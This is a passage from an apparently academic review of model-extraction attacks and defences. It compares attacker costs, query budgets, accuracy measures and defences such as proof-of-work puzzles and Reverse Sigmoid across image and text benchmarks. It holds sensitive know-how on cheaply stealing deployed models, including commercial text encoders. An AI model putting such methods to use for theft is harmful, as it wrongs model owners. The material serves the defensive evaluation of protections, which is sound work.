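Shafran and colleagues tested the common assumption that theft spares the attacker from collecting and labelling data. They gave attackers different shares of the target's training data, starting from none, and let them add other queries, such as random noise, photographs from other collections, or synthetic images from the DFME attack. In the main comparison, each attacker got as many queries in total as the target had training examples, except that DFME got 20 million. They ran similar tests on MNLI,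 a language task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

The attacker's own data mattered most. On CIFAR-10, extra queries improved an attacker's performance by up to 50% if it had 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% if it had half. On MNLI, where the target had 83.6% accuracy, a tenth of the training data was enough to reach 77.9%, and half was enough to reach 81.9%.

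The most important test of the attacker's alternatives kept the training examples the same and changed only the labels. One attacker trained on the target's full probabilities, another on its top labels, and a third on the true labels, which require no theft. All three reached nearly the same accuracy. With 30% of the training data, they also learned at a similar speed. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the target acts as a "labeling oracle", meaning that the attacker gets labels from it but learns little else.

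The target's answers helped when the attacker had little data. An attacker who had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and also sent the target random noise reached 26.4% accuracy by training on the target's top labels, and 47.2% by training on its full probabilities. With 10% of the images, the figures were 81.3% and 82.6%.

For an attacker who could label the same images independently, S0 and B are therefore almost equal. The theft saves the price of the labels but adds hardly any accuracy. An attacker who has the images but cannot label them has a much lower B and a large stealing advantage.

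Shafran and colleagues also examined why unrelated queries help. They built a target that gave false but consistent answers when it was unsure about an input. Unrelated queries then became much less useful on CIFAR-10, and some attackers did worse than they would have with their own data alone. On MNLI the effect was weaker for queries made of real words, because these resembled the training data. The researchers concluded that an attacker cannot get by with both little data and few queries if answers to unrelated inputs contain little information about the task.

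That condition matters because an ordinary target's answers to unrelated inputs often contain such information. The altered target was also an experimental tool, not a practical service. At one of the stricter settings, its own accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.5% to 60.4%.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, replied with a more efficient attack. They agreed that existing attacks were wasteful, especially those that train an image generator. Their attacker takes photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and favours classes whose names are close in meaning to the target's classes. The attacker trains the substitute first on small versions of the pictures, which saves computing time. The attacker also evens out the target's probabilities, so that the substitute learns more from how the unlikely classes compare.

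With 100,000 queries and no images from the target's own distribution, the substitute reached 94.4% on CIFAR-10, against 95.0% for the target, and 72.3% on CIFAR-100, against 77.3%. In the same tests, DFME used 20 million queries and reached only 40.6% on CIFAR-10 and 7.3% on CIFAR-100. The size of the gap between the substitute and DFME is uncertain, since Yang and colleagues measured 88.1% for DFME on CIFAR-10.

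This result shows that an undefended target can be easy to steal without its own kind of data, but not how much the theft added. ImageNet's photographs are already labelled and include dogs, cats, ships and trucks. An attacker could group those labels into CIFAR-10's classes and train a model on the photographs without querying the target. Zhu and colleagues compared their attack with other attacks, so B for this attacker remains unknown.

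The attack without real images in *Attackers Can Do Better*, by Oliynyk and colleagues, also needed far fewer than 20 million queries, but it raises the same problem because its pictures came from a public image generator. If the attacker asks the generator for a truck, the picture already has a label without any query to the target model. The stolen model should be compared with a model trained on those labels.

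The 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues recommends comparing a new attack with earlier attacks that make the same assumptions. This ranks attacks fairly, but a provider also needs to compare the attack with what the attacker could have had without one.

### What theft saves

Shafran and colleagues estimated costs with a simple formula:

cost = number of examples · (price per label + price of collecting one example)

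They treated collecting CIFAR-10's images as practically free, because anyone can gather them from the internet. Labelling all 60,000 would cost $2,000 at Google's prices or $2,400 at Amazon's. An attacker who needs 20 million queries saves money only if each one costs less than $0.00012, while an attacker who needs only 3,000 saves money at any price below $0.80 per query.

These break-even prices compare models of different quality. Since a tenth of the training images produced 79.2% accuracy, an attacker with 3,000 images would probably end up with a model far below the target's 95.5%. Comparing the costs of reaching the same accuracy is fairer. If the target only supplies labels, the attacker needs the same number of labels from either source, so the break-even price of an answer is the market price of a label, which is $0.04 at Amazon's rate.

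Actual query prices can be much lower. *SSLGuard* (2022) uses an Amazon price of $1 per 1,000 queries. At that price, a label from the target costs one-fortieth as much as one from a labelling service. Theft can therefore save money even though, as Shafran and colleagues point out, it may teach the attacker little beyond the labels. The saving is larger where labels need experts, as they acknowledge for medical data.

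Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, build this kind of comparison into formal definitions. The stealing sample size n(ε) is the smallest number of queries with which the attacker can expect to build a copy whose error, measured against the target, is at most ε. They then compare the cost of stealing with the cost of collecting data independently:

attack strength = lim inf (as ε → 0) of [n_own(ε) · c_own] / [n_steal(ε) · c_steal]

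defence strength = lim inf (as ε → 0) of [n_defended(ε) · c_steal] / [n_own(ε) · c_own]

Here n_own is the number of examples the attacker would need to collect independently, and n_steal and n_defended are the numbers of queries the attacker needs without and with the defence. c_own and c_steal are the costs of one example and one query. The lim inf equals the ordinary limit when that limit exists. An attack strength above 1 means stealing is cheaper than collecting examples independently. Wang and colleagues call an attack or a defence "potent" if its strength is infinite. They compare defences only at the same utility loss, which is the average error a defence adds to the answers honest users get.

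Suppose an attacker could reach 90% accuracy with either 50,000 labels at $0.05 each or 10,000 stolen answers at $0.001 each. The labels would cost $2,500 and the stolen answers $10, so stealing would be 250 times cheaper.

A defence that forces the attacker to send ten times as many queries raises the cost of the theft only to $100, which is still 25 times cheaper than getting a model without stealing. The two cost the same only when the defence multiplies the number of queries by 250, to 2.5 million.

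Costs that both routes share make stealing look less attractive but do not change the break-even point. If training costs $200 either way, the total is $2,700 without stealing and $210 with it, so stealing is only 13 times cheaper. The defence still has to multiply the number of queries the attacker needs by 250 to make the totals equal.

In this example, the $10 that pays for the undefended theft would buy only 200 labels. When R is calculated at a comparable cost for an attacker with $10 and no labelled data, B is therefore the accuracy of a model trained on 200 labels, not 50,000.

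The formulas by Wang and colleagues leave out public models. If a free model already has 90% accuracy, the attacker has no reason to pay for labels or queries.

The main expense of training a model can be computing rather than labels. An encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers for other models to use, can learn from unlabelled data. *SSLGuard* puts the computing cost of training one such encoder at $5,713.92 and the cost of stealing it at $72.49, about 79 times less. According to *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), copying a commercial text encoder from OpenAI or Cohere cost less than $300, including up to $198 for training the copy.

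In these cases, Shafran and colleagues' argument about labels does not apply, because the attacker is avoiding the cost of computing. But training from scratch may be the wrong comparison. If a public encoder is good enough for the attacker's purpose, the attacker can use it for free. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues describe the cost of building a model from scratch as an open question, and add that query fees are only a lower bound on the cost of stealing one.

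### A copy that is good enough

Wang and colleagues define both strengths in the limit, as the copy gets ever closer to the target. A real attacker stops when the copy is good enough, and the limit can be a poor guide to what happens at that point.

One of their examples is a target that computes a straight line. Without a defence, two answers are enough to find the line exactly. Data that the attacker collects elsewhere contain random noise, so the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Suppose the error is exactly 1/n and every observation or query costs the same. A copy with an error of 0.001 needs 1,000 observations or two queries, so stealing is 500 times cheaper. A copy with an error of 0.1 needs ten observations or two queries, so stealing is only five times cheaper. The attack strength is infinite because this ratio grows without limit as the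 permitted error shrinks, but an attacker satisfied with an error of 0.1 only replaces ten observations with two queries.

The limit can also make a defence look too strong. Wang and colleagues study a defence that adds the same constant to every answer. They prove that no defence with the same utility loss can do better by more than a constant factor against an attacker who averages the answers to nearby queries. Suppose a service estimates house prices and adds $1,000 to each estimate. The copy learns to add the $1,000 too. An attacker who wants an error below $1,000 can never succeed, however many queries they make, so the defence strength is infinite. But an attacker who would accept errors of $5,000 needs few extra queries, if any.

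The opposite mistake is also possible. A defence might multiply the number of queries by 1,000 at the accuracy attackers want, yet not count as potent because its strength in the limit is finite. A provider can avoid both mistakes by calculating the ratio of costs at the largest error the attacker would accept, instead of in the limit.

### Raising the price without lowering the accuracy

If cost determines whether theft is worthwhile, a defence can work without making the substitute any worse. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that requires a user's computer to solve a puzzle before the user can read an answer. The answer is unchanged, so a patient attacker gets the same substitute as without the defence, and both the accuracy drop and R are zero.

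The puzzle resembles the one used in Bitcoin mining. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer must find an ending that makes a standard scrambling function turn the whole string into a binary number starting with k zeros. The only method is trial and error, which takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The server can check a solution in one step.

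The defence gives harder puzzles to users whose queries seem to reveal more about the target. To estimate how much a query reveals, the provider trains many models on separate parts of the training data, 50 of them for CIFAR-10. The more these models disagree about a query, the more its answer reveals about particular parts of the data. The provider adds up the estimates for each user and compares the total with the one expected from an honest user who had sent the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

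Dziedzic and colleagues tested the defence on a CIFAR-10 target with 95.6% accuracy. The times below cover only the queries, and the increases are calculated from them.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Increase | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 1.2 times | – |
| Knockoff Nets, with unrelated photographs | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 86,185 seconds | 174 times | 87.8% |
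| DFME, with synthetic images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 9 times | 87.2% |
| MixMatch, with images like the target's | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 1.2 times | 91.7% |

MixMatch, which also learns from images that the target never labels, produced the best substitute. Its queries came from the same distribution as an honest user's, so they did not trigger harder puzzles. The defence therefore hardly slowed this attacker, who needs the target mainly for labels.

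Even the 174-fold increase looks smaller in dollars. The Knockoff Nets attacker has to keep a computer busy for about 24 hours solving the puzzles. *Can't Hide Behind the API* gives a rental price of $0.74 an hour for a machine with a powerful graphics card, so the puzzles would cost about $18. At $0.001 per query, the answers would cost another $30. Judging by the results of Shafran and colleagues, training a model of similar accuracy independently would take between a tenth and a half of CIFAR-10's training labels, which would cost between $200 and $1,000 at Amazon's price. The estimate is rough, but theft is probably still cheaper, though the delay itself might put the attacker off.

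The provider could set harder puzzles, but honest users would then wait longer. Dziedzic and colleagues chose a setting that keeps an honest user's total time below twice the original. They acknowledge that faster hardware solves the puzzles sooner, which helps an attacker who can afford it.

Stealing an encoder can save thousands of dollars in computing, but encoders are harder to protect with these puzzles. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) gives two reasons. An encoder returns no class probabilities from which the provider could estimate how much an answer reveals. Customers also use encoders for many different tasks, so almost any query could come from an honest user, and the provider has no clear pattern of normal use to guide how hard the puzzles should be.

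## How dataset complexity changes the meaning of a drop

How well an attacker could do without stealing the model depends partly on the task. Almost anyone can train a model to read neat handwritten digits, but training one to tell 200 bird species apart takes thousands of expert-labelled photographs. A ten-point drop in accuracy can therefore make a stolen digit classifier useless, while a stolen bird classifier with the same drop is still well worth having.

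Dataset complexity is how hard the target's task is to learn. A task is harder if it has more classes, if the classes look alike or if the examples within each class vary a lot. The best achievable accuracy on a harder task is usually lower. The number of classes alone is a poor guide to complexity. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, ranging from animals to cars and park benches, while CUB-200-2011 has only 200, all birds, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SECURITYNET*, consider the two about equally complex.

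The same pictures can also be used for tasks of different difficulty. In *ML-DOCTOR*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) sorted the CelebA face photographs into eight classes, according to whether the person wore heavy make-up, was smiling and had a slightly open mouth. Sorting the same faces by hair colour would be a different task with its own best achievable accuracy.

Dataset complexity is separate from the size of the target model, since a company can use a very large network for an easy task. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 targets, one with about 5 million parameters and two with about 21 million. With 45,000 queries from the same kind of data as the target's, substitutes that all had the same design reached 95.3%, 95.3% and 95.4% accuracy, so the target's size made almost no difference. The copy of the smallest target was 3.5 points more accurate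 than the target itself. Liu and colleagues used five network designs and also found no clear relation between the target's design and the success of the theft.

For this reason, Oliynyk and colleagues measure an attack's efficiency in queries per training example of the target. Their earlier survey had suggested queries per parameter, which would make an attack look more efficient whenever the target's owner chose a larger network than the task needed.

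### Four ways to express one drop

Let S0 again be the substitute's accuracy without the defence and Sd its accuracy with it. Researchers can describe the difference in at least four ways:

- In points, it is S0 − Sd.
- As a share of the original accuracy, it is (S0 − Sd) / S0.
- The growth of the error rate is (1 − Sd) / (1 − S0), which shows how many times more mistakes the substitute makes.
- Accuracy corrected for guessing is (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the accuracy and c the accuracy of guessing. It is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Comparing its values at S0 and Sd shows how much of the substitute's skill survives.

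In this invented example, a defence lowers the accuracy of three stolen models by ten points each. The last row shows R, the share of the stealing advantage that the defence removes.

| | Digits | Vehicles | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Accuracy without the defence | 99% | 95% | 75% |
| Accuracy with the defence | 89% | 85% | 65% |
| Attacker's alternative | 97% | 80% | 40% |
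| Drop in points | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of original accuracy lost | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Growth of the error rate | 11-fold | 3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Corrected accuracy that survives | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| Stealing advantage removed | 500% | 67% | 29% |

The digit reader's error rate rises by a far larger factor than the others'. A business using it to read order forms would have had to correct one digit in 100 before the drop and one in nine after it. However, all three models keep nearly the same share of their corrected accuracy, with the plant classifier losing slightly more than the other two.

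The stealing advantage gives a third result. The digit thief's model is eight points less accurate than one they could have had without stealing. The vehicle thief still gains five points from the theft, and the plant thief gains 25. Depending on the measure, a researcher could honestly report that this defence works equally well on all three tasks, or that it works well on digits and poorly on plants.

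Three of the measures are more alike than they look. When corrected accuracy at Sd is divided by corrected accuracy at S0, the term 1 − c cancels, and the share lost is (S0 − Sd) / (S0 − c). So the share of original accuracy, the share of corrected accuracy and R all have the same form:

share lost = (S0 − Sd) / (S0 − baseline)

Share of original accuracy uses a baseline of zero, corrected accuracy uses the accuracy of guessing, and R uses the accuracy of the attacker's alternative. Correcting for guessing is therefore right for an attacker who could otherwise only guess, but it makes the defence look weaker than it is against an attacker with a better alternative. In the digits example, changing the baseline from guessing (10%) to the attacker's alternative (97%) raises the share lost from 11% to 500%.

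Growth of the error rate instead compares the drop with the gap between S0 and perfect accuracy. It suits an attacker who loses something with every mistake, but it doesn't account for the alternatives the attacker could have used.

The correction for guessing matters most when a task has few classes. Before rescaling, it subtracts 50 points from the accuracy if there are two equally common classes, but only one point if there are 100. If some classes are more common than others, c should be the accuracy a model would get by always choosing the most common class. For example, a model meant to detect faulty parts might be right 95% of the time by calling every part sound, so c would be 95%.

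### The measures on real defences

Lee and colleagues tested their 2018 defence, Reverse Sigmoid, on six datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), film reviews classed as positive or negative, and the photograph collections CIFAR-10, STL-10 and CIFAR-100. They reported the fidelity of substitutes with and without the defence. The other columns are calculated from those figures, assuming that a guess would match the target as often as if all classes were equally common.

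| Dataset | Fidelity without defence | Fidelity with defence | Drop in points | Growth of disagreement | Corrected fidelity that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 95% | 70% | 25 | 6.0-fold | 71% |
| MNIST | 93% | 68% | 25 | 4.6-fold | 70% |
| Film reviews | 84% | 60% | 24 | 2.5-fold | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 40% | 42 | 3.3-fold | 42% |
| STL-10 | 62% | 37% | 25 | 1.7-fold | 52% |
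| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 2% | 46 | 1.9-fold | 2% |

On CIFAR-100, the defence left the substitute doing little better than guessing, but its disagreement with the target less than doubled, because it was already 52% without the defence and cannot exceed 100%. The relative increase in error therefore understates the damage on hard tasks, where the substitute makes many mistakes even without the defence.

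The drops on the film reviews and STL-10 are nearly the same in percentage points, but the substitute's 60% fidelity on the two-class film reviews is close to the 50% expected from guessing, while its 37% on the ten-class STL-10 is still well above the expected 10%.

Yang and colleagues tested Reverse Sigmoid against the same attacks on several datasets. Against DFME, which uses artificial images, the defence lowered the substitute's accuracy from 88.1% to 67.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.5% to 19.5% on CIFAR-100. The drop is about 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 7 on CIFAR-100, so the defence appears to work about three times better on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset. As a share of the original accuracy, however, the losses are 23% and 26%, which makes the defence appear slightly better on CIFAR-100.

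A fixed threshold in points has very different effects in these cases. If the required drop is 20 points, the CIFAR-10 result meets it. On CIFAR-100, the defence would have to reduce the substitute's accuracy to 6.5%, a loss of three quarters.

### Whether complex tasks are harder to steal

Lee and colleagues wrote that models for easy datasets are easier to attack and harder to defend. Their results support the first claim. When the target had no defence, substitutes matched it on 93–95% of the digit and clothing pictures, but on only 62% of those in STL-10 and 48% of those in CIFAR-100.

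The evidence that easy datasets are harder to defend is weaker. Substitutes for the two easiest datasets kept about 70% of their corrected fidelity, more than the others. But Lee and colleagues tuned the defence separately for each dataset to cause a drop of at least 20%, so similar drops are expected. If easy datasets were harder to defend, they should have needed more distortion to reach that drop.

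Lee and colleagues measured distortion with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which increases as the returned probabilities move further from the true ones. The divergence was 3.27 for MNIST, 1.72 for Fashion-MNIST, 2.20 for STL-10, 2.30 for CIFAR-100 and 0.48 for film reviews. MNIST needed the most distortion, which fits the claim that easier datasets need more, but Fashion-MNIST needed less than STL-10 and CIFAR-100, the two hardest datasets.

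They also defended four CIFAR-10 targets of different accuracy. The gap between the defended target and the substitute was 37 points for a target with 75% accuracy and 1 point for a target with 24%. They concluded that the defence works better on accurate targets. But a substitute for the 24% target had little accuracy to lose. To separate the effect of the defence from this limit, we would need to know how accurate a substitute for each target is without the defence.

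Three years later, Liu and colleagues studied task difficulty more directly. They trained 20 targets, one for each combination of five network designs and four datasets, and repeated each experiment ten times. They resized all pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and divided each dataset into four equal parts. The owner used two parts to train and test the target, and the attacker queried the target with pictures from the third part.

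Liu and colleagues ranked the datasets by judgement. They considered Fashion-MNIST the simplest because its pictures are grey, followed by UTKFace, which has colour pictures of faces, CelebA, which has about ten times as many faces, and STL-10, whose classes range from cats to ships. The order is debatable, since more training pictures usually make a task easier to learn. For one network design, fidelity was 92.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 52.4% on STL-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so the number of classes cannot explain the difference.

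Other differences between the STL-10 and Fashion-MNIST experiments can explain the results. The STL-10 experiment used 13,000 pictures, split into four parts of 3,250, while each Fashion-MNIST part had 17,500. The attacker and the owner therefore each had less than a fifth as many pictures on STL-10. The STL-10 target models were also poor. They classified all their training pictures correctly but only 52–59% of new ones, against 88–92% for Fashion-MNIST. They had overfitted, meaning that they had memorised their training pictures instead of learning features that apply to others.

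Overfitting seems to make theft harder even when the task stays the same. On the two face datasets, Liu and colleagues found that stealing became less successful as the owner increased the target's training from 10 to 100 passes through the data. They suggest that an attacker without the exact training pictures cannot reproduce what the target has memorised. The 40-point gap between Fashion-MNIST and STL-10 thus reflects task difficulty, the small amount of data and overfitting, in unknown proportions.

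Zhang and colleagues avoided small, poorly trained targets by downloading models that other people had published. They attacked 389 of these models, using half of each target's training images and the full probabilities in every answer. They then divided the substitutes' average accuracy by the targets'. The ratio was 0.95 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 0.80 for CIFAR-10 and 0.50 for ImageNet, where the substitutes averaged 36.3% and the targets 73.1%. Substitutes did even worse on the bird photographs, although the targets were about as accurate as for ImageNet. The attacker had about 5,000 bird pictures, or 25 for each of 200 species.

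These ratios come from a single 2023 attack that was not especially strong. The attacker trained a fairly small network for 30 passes through the data. Using a larger network made the substitutes worse, by an average of 29% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100. Larger networks can learn more but usually need more training, so the attacker had probably stopped too early. Zhang and colleagues mention that an earlier attack did better on the bird photographs because both the target and the substitute started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

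Attackers' results differ widely even on CIFAR-10. Starting from pretrained networks, Oliynyk and colleagues trained substitutes that reached 93–95% accuracy with 20,000 queries, even though the targets returned only labels. Zhang and colleagues' attacker had about 25,000 images and the target's output probabilities, but its substitutes averaged only four fifths of the target's accuracy.

### Accurate targets and strong attacks

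Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate targets tended to have less accurate copies on each of four datasets. The correlation was −0.84 on ImageNet and −0.87 on CIFAR-100 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). Most ImageNet targets with more than 75% accuracy had copies below 40%. The copy of RegNetY-320, a network with about 145 million parameters, was 25.6% accurate.

Oliynyk and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion two years later. When the substitute used the same kind of data and the same network design as the target, fidelity rose from 90.6% to 93.5% and then 96.8% as the target's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 93.6% and then 97.1%. Their explanation is that mistakes are harder to copy than correct answers, and a more accurate target makes fewer of them. Their copy of the most accurate target reproduced 98% of its correct answers but only 51% of its mistakes.

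The two results may differ because the substitutes started from different values. One of the substitutes in *Attackers Can Do Better* also began with random values. When it learned from 45,000 artificial pictures, its fidelity was 68% for the two targets that had also started from random values, but only 51% for the most accurate target, which had started from a pretrained network. The most accurate targets may therefore be the hardest to copy for an attacker without a pretrained network and the easiest for an attacker who has one. If so, the attacker's starting network explains the RegNetY-320 result better than the target's size does.

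Results from 2025 suggest that strong attacks lose little accuracy on complex tasks. The table shows each substitute's accuracy as a share of the target's when the target has no defence, calculated from tests by Yang and colleagues. None of these attacks queries the target with real images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 37% | 12% | 14% |
| DFME | 92% | 34% | 38% |
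| Dual Student | 96% | 59% | 74% |
| DisGUIDE | 98% | 88% | 99% |

The DFME results seem to support the older ones, since the attack nearly succeeds on CIFAR-10 and fails on the other two datasets. But DisGUIDE's ImageNet substitute is almost as accurate as its target (61.6% against 62.1%). The CIFAR-100 model looks harder to steal than the ImageNet model in every row, but attackers had 10 million queries for CIFAR-100 and 20 million for ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues' attack used public photographs to bring a CIFAR-100 substitute within five points of its target's accuracy, which also shows that a hard task gives a provider little lasting protection.

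### Attacks that fail without a defence

DaST's substitute for CIFAR-100 had 9.5% accuracy without any defence, while the target had 78.5%. Model-Guardian, the defence by Yang and colleagues, lowered the substitute's accuracy to 2.6%. That is a loss of 73% of its accuracy, a drop of 7 points, or an 8% increase in errors. None of these figures matters to the provider, because a plant or animal classifier that is wrong nine times out of ten was already useless without the defence.

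Such results can make a defence look better or worse than it is. A defence that cuts the substitute's accuracy from 9.5% to 2.6% may look impressive as a relative drop, while one tested only against failed attacks can look weak in percentage points, because there were fewer than ten points to lose. If researchers average the drops over several attacks, each failed attack lowers the average drop in points. An evaluation should therefore first show that the undefended attack works, by reporting the substitute's accuracy alongside that of the target and the attacker's alternative.

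A task isn't safe just because one attack fails. DisGUIDE's substitute reached 69.5% on the same CIFAR-100 target that DaST failed to copy. A provider who tested only DaST would have concluded that the model needed no defence.

Most published attacks have not been tested on a hard task. In their 2025 review of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues found that 45 used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only eight used CIFAR-100. Attacks generally did better on MNIST than on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10, SVHN or a collection of German traffic signs. According to the review, an attack by Milli and colleagues that sends the model random noise works only on MNIST and fails on CIFAR-10.

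On MNIST, a substitute model can reach well over 90% accuracy when the victim model is undefended, which leaves plenty of room for a large drop. But an accurate digit classifier is easy to get without stealing one, so a small drop would often be enough to make the attack useless. Large drops on MNIST are therefore weak evidence that a defence would protect a model that is expensive to build.

The review adds that attacks with artificial images typically need more than 100 queries for every example in the target's training set, even for CIFAR-10's small images. It is not known whether they would still work on large, detailed photographs with a realistic number of queries. A provider whose model handles such photographs cannot infer much from a drop on CIFAR-10, because both the undefended attack and the alternative may be quite different for that model.

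### Whether a drop matters less on a complex task

People easily confuse the claim that complex tasks are harder to steal with the claim that a given accuracy drop matters less on them, but either can be true without the other. The first is about how close a substitute comes to its target when there is no defence, and the second is about how much of the benefit of theft remains after the drop.

Suppose a target has 90% accuracy, the undefended substitute has 50%, and the attacker's alternative has 48%. The target is hard to steal, yet a drop of two points in the substitute's accuracy removes the attacker's whole advantage. If the substitute instead reaches 89% and the alternative is still 48%, the target is easy to steal, and a drop of ten points leaves the attacker with an advantage of 31 points.

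In the three-task example, the ten-point drop matters least for plants because the alternative has only 40% accuracy. Such a weak alternative is plausible for a hard task, because labelling may require experts and a model learns less from a small labelled set about 100 similar classes than about ten distinct ones. Complexity makes the drop less important only indirectly, by making a weak alternative more likely.

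ImageNet is an exception. It is one of the harder tasks in this research, but anyone can download a good classifier for it. Zhang and colleagues downloaded their target models, which averaged 73.1% accuracy, twice that of the copies their attack produced. Those copies are useless to someone who wants an ImageNet classifier, even if no defence has lowered their accuracy. A private bird classifier could be no harder to learn, but if nobody has published a similar one, a thief might still want a copy that has lost ten or twenty points of accuracy.

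A hard task can also make a small drop more important. If customers would accept a plant classifier with 70% accuracy but not one with 65%, the drop from 75% to 65% leaves it with no commercial value, even though the drop removes only 29% of the stealing advantage. The vehicle classifier would still be acceptable at 85% after the same ten-point drop.

Average accuracy across all classes can hide how a drop affects a particular attacker. The 2025 review describes experiments by Okada and colleagues in which the attacker wanted to copy the target's behaviour on only some classes. With the same number of queries, the substitute scored higher than when the attacker tried to copy all the classes, which is a more complex task.

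In the plant example, the defended substitute might have 65% accuracy over all 100 species but 90% on the ten crops an attacker cares about. Anyone judging the defence by the overall drop would then overestimate its protection. Reporting accuracy for each class would reveal the problem, as would testing an attacker who trains only on the crops.

### The complexity of the attacker's own data

An attacker learns the task from the pictures they send, so the complexity of those pictures also matters. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues compared three sources of pictures for the same ten classes: CIFAR-10 itself, the more difficult CINIC-10, and an image generator. With 45,000 queries, substitutes trained on CIFAR-10 reached about 95% accuracy, those trained on CINIC-10 reached 88–91%, and those trained on generated pictures reached 74–79%.

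They conclude that an attacker should prefer data at least as complex as the target's. They judge complexity by testing a substitute on pictures the attacker has set aside, and count the attacker's data as more complex if the substitute scores lower there than on CIFAR-10. The comparison does not isolate complexity, however, because the CINIC-10 pictures also differ from the artificial ones in being real photographs.

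Complex pictures also help less when they show something unrelated. Zhang and colleagues repeated their attack with ImageNet photographs instead of data like the target's. The substitutes' accuracy fell by an average of 28% on SVHN and 19% on CIFAR-10. SVHN's house numbers are easy to learn, but they look less like ImageNet's photographs than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles do. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to pictures of the same subjects as the target's.

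The attacker's data also affects whether the attacker knows how good the copy is. For the attacks in *Attackers Can Do Better*, the next table compares the accuracy attackers would have measured on their own test pictures with the true accuracy on CIFAR-10. All the copies had the same design and used 45,000 queries.

| Attacker's pictures | Target's accuracy | Accuracy the attacker measures | True accuracy | Error of the estimate |
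|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 91.8% | 67.2% | 87.6% | 20 points too low |
| CINIC-10 | 93.6% | 71.0% | 89.4% | 18 points too low |
| CINIC-10 | 97.1% | 77.5% | 91.4% | 14 points too low |
| Artificial | 91.8% | 93.3% | 78.9% | 14 points too high |
| Artificial | 93.6% | 95.1% | 77.1% | 18 points too high |
| Artificial | 97.1% | 97.7% | 73.8% | 24 points too high |

The attacker with artificial pictures would have been most confident about the worst copy. Measuring fidelity instead would not have helped, because that copy's fidelity was 97.5% on the attacker's test pictures but 74.0% on CIFAR-10.

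These errors are as large as many of the accuracy drops that researchers report for defences. An attacker would normally switch to an alternative once the stolen model became worse than it, but an error this large can lead them to keep the stolen model. Suppose the attacker in the last row could also have had a model with 80% accuracy. The stolen copy is six points less accurate, but the attacker believes it is almost 18 points more accurate and keeps it, so each further point of accuracy lost makes the attacker's product worse.

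An attacker with CINIC-10 could make the opposite mistake and discard a copy with 88% accuracy because it seemed to have only 67%. A few hundred labelled pictures like the target's own would correct either mistake. Such pictures are easy to get for cats and trucks, but if the task needs expert labels, the attacker may have copied the model partly to avoid paying for them.

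## What the stolen model is for

Even when a stolen copy is better than any alternative, its usefulness depends on what the attacker wants it for. *RADEP* (Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants to stop paying for queries or to prepare further attacks on the target. Other attackers want to sell a rival service or improve a model they are already building. These purposes call for different measures of the copy. Even where accuracy is the right measure, a one-point drop can make the copy useless to one attacker, while another can tolerate a drop of 20 points.

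### When an answer is worth having

Suppose the attacker uses the copy to make decisions, such as which invoices to pay automatically. A right answer earns v and a wrong one costs c. At accuracy a, the average answer is worth:

value per answer = a · v − (1 − a) · c

This is positive only if a is above c/(v + c), the break-even accuracy. The table shows what 100 answers are worth to three users before and after a defence lowers the copy's accuracy from 96% to 93%.

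| Cost of a wrong answer | Break-even accuracy | 100 answers at 96% | 100 answers at 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19v | 95% | gain of 20v | loss of 40v |
| 9v | 90% | gain of 60v | gain of 30v |
| v | 50% | gain of 92v | gain of 86v |

The first user has to give up the copy, the second loses half the profit, and the third hardly notices. Oliynyk judged that in many cases a drop of about three points is probably too small to make the attack useless, and that is true here for the second and third users.

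By the same formula, using a copy is profitable only if c/v is below a/(1 − a), which is 24 at 96% accuracy and about 13 at 93%. The defence therefore makes the copy unprofitable only for users who lose between 13 and 24 times as much from a wrong answer as they earn from a right one. Users with a lower ratio still profit, and those with a higher ratio would not have profited even without the defence.

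In one test by Chakraborty and colleagues, the owner trained a digit classifier on deliberately altered images to make the classifier harder to steal. The copy's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 88.9%. By the break-even formula, this drop makes the copy no longer worth using for a narrow range of users, those for whom a mistake costs between 8.0 and 10.4 times as much as a right answer earns.

Users don't have to act on every answer, however. Suppose the 93% copy is right 98% of the time on the 80% of inputs where it is most confident, and 73% of the time on the rest. The user who loses 19v on each mistake can act on the confident answers and check the others by hand. Out of 100 inputs, 78.4 confident answers are right and 1.6 are wrong, a gain of 48v before the cost of the checks. The drop to 93% would not make the copy useless to this user unless the defence also made the copy's confidence a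 poor guide to its mistakes, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

### Avoiding the fees

An attacker who wants to avoid fees has another option, which is to go on paying. Paying gets the target's accuracy, while the copy saves the fee on every answer but makes more mistakes. Each answer that changes from right to wrong costs the user v + c, so the copy is the better choice only if:

target's accuracy − copy's accuracy < fee / (v + c)

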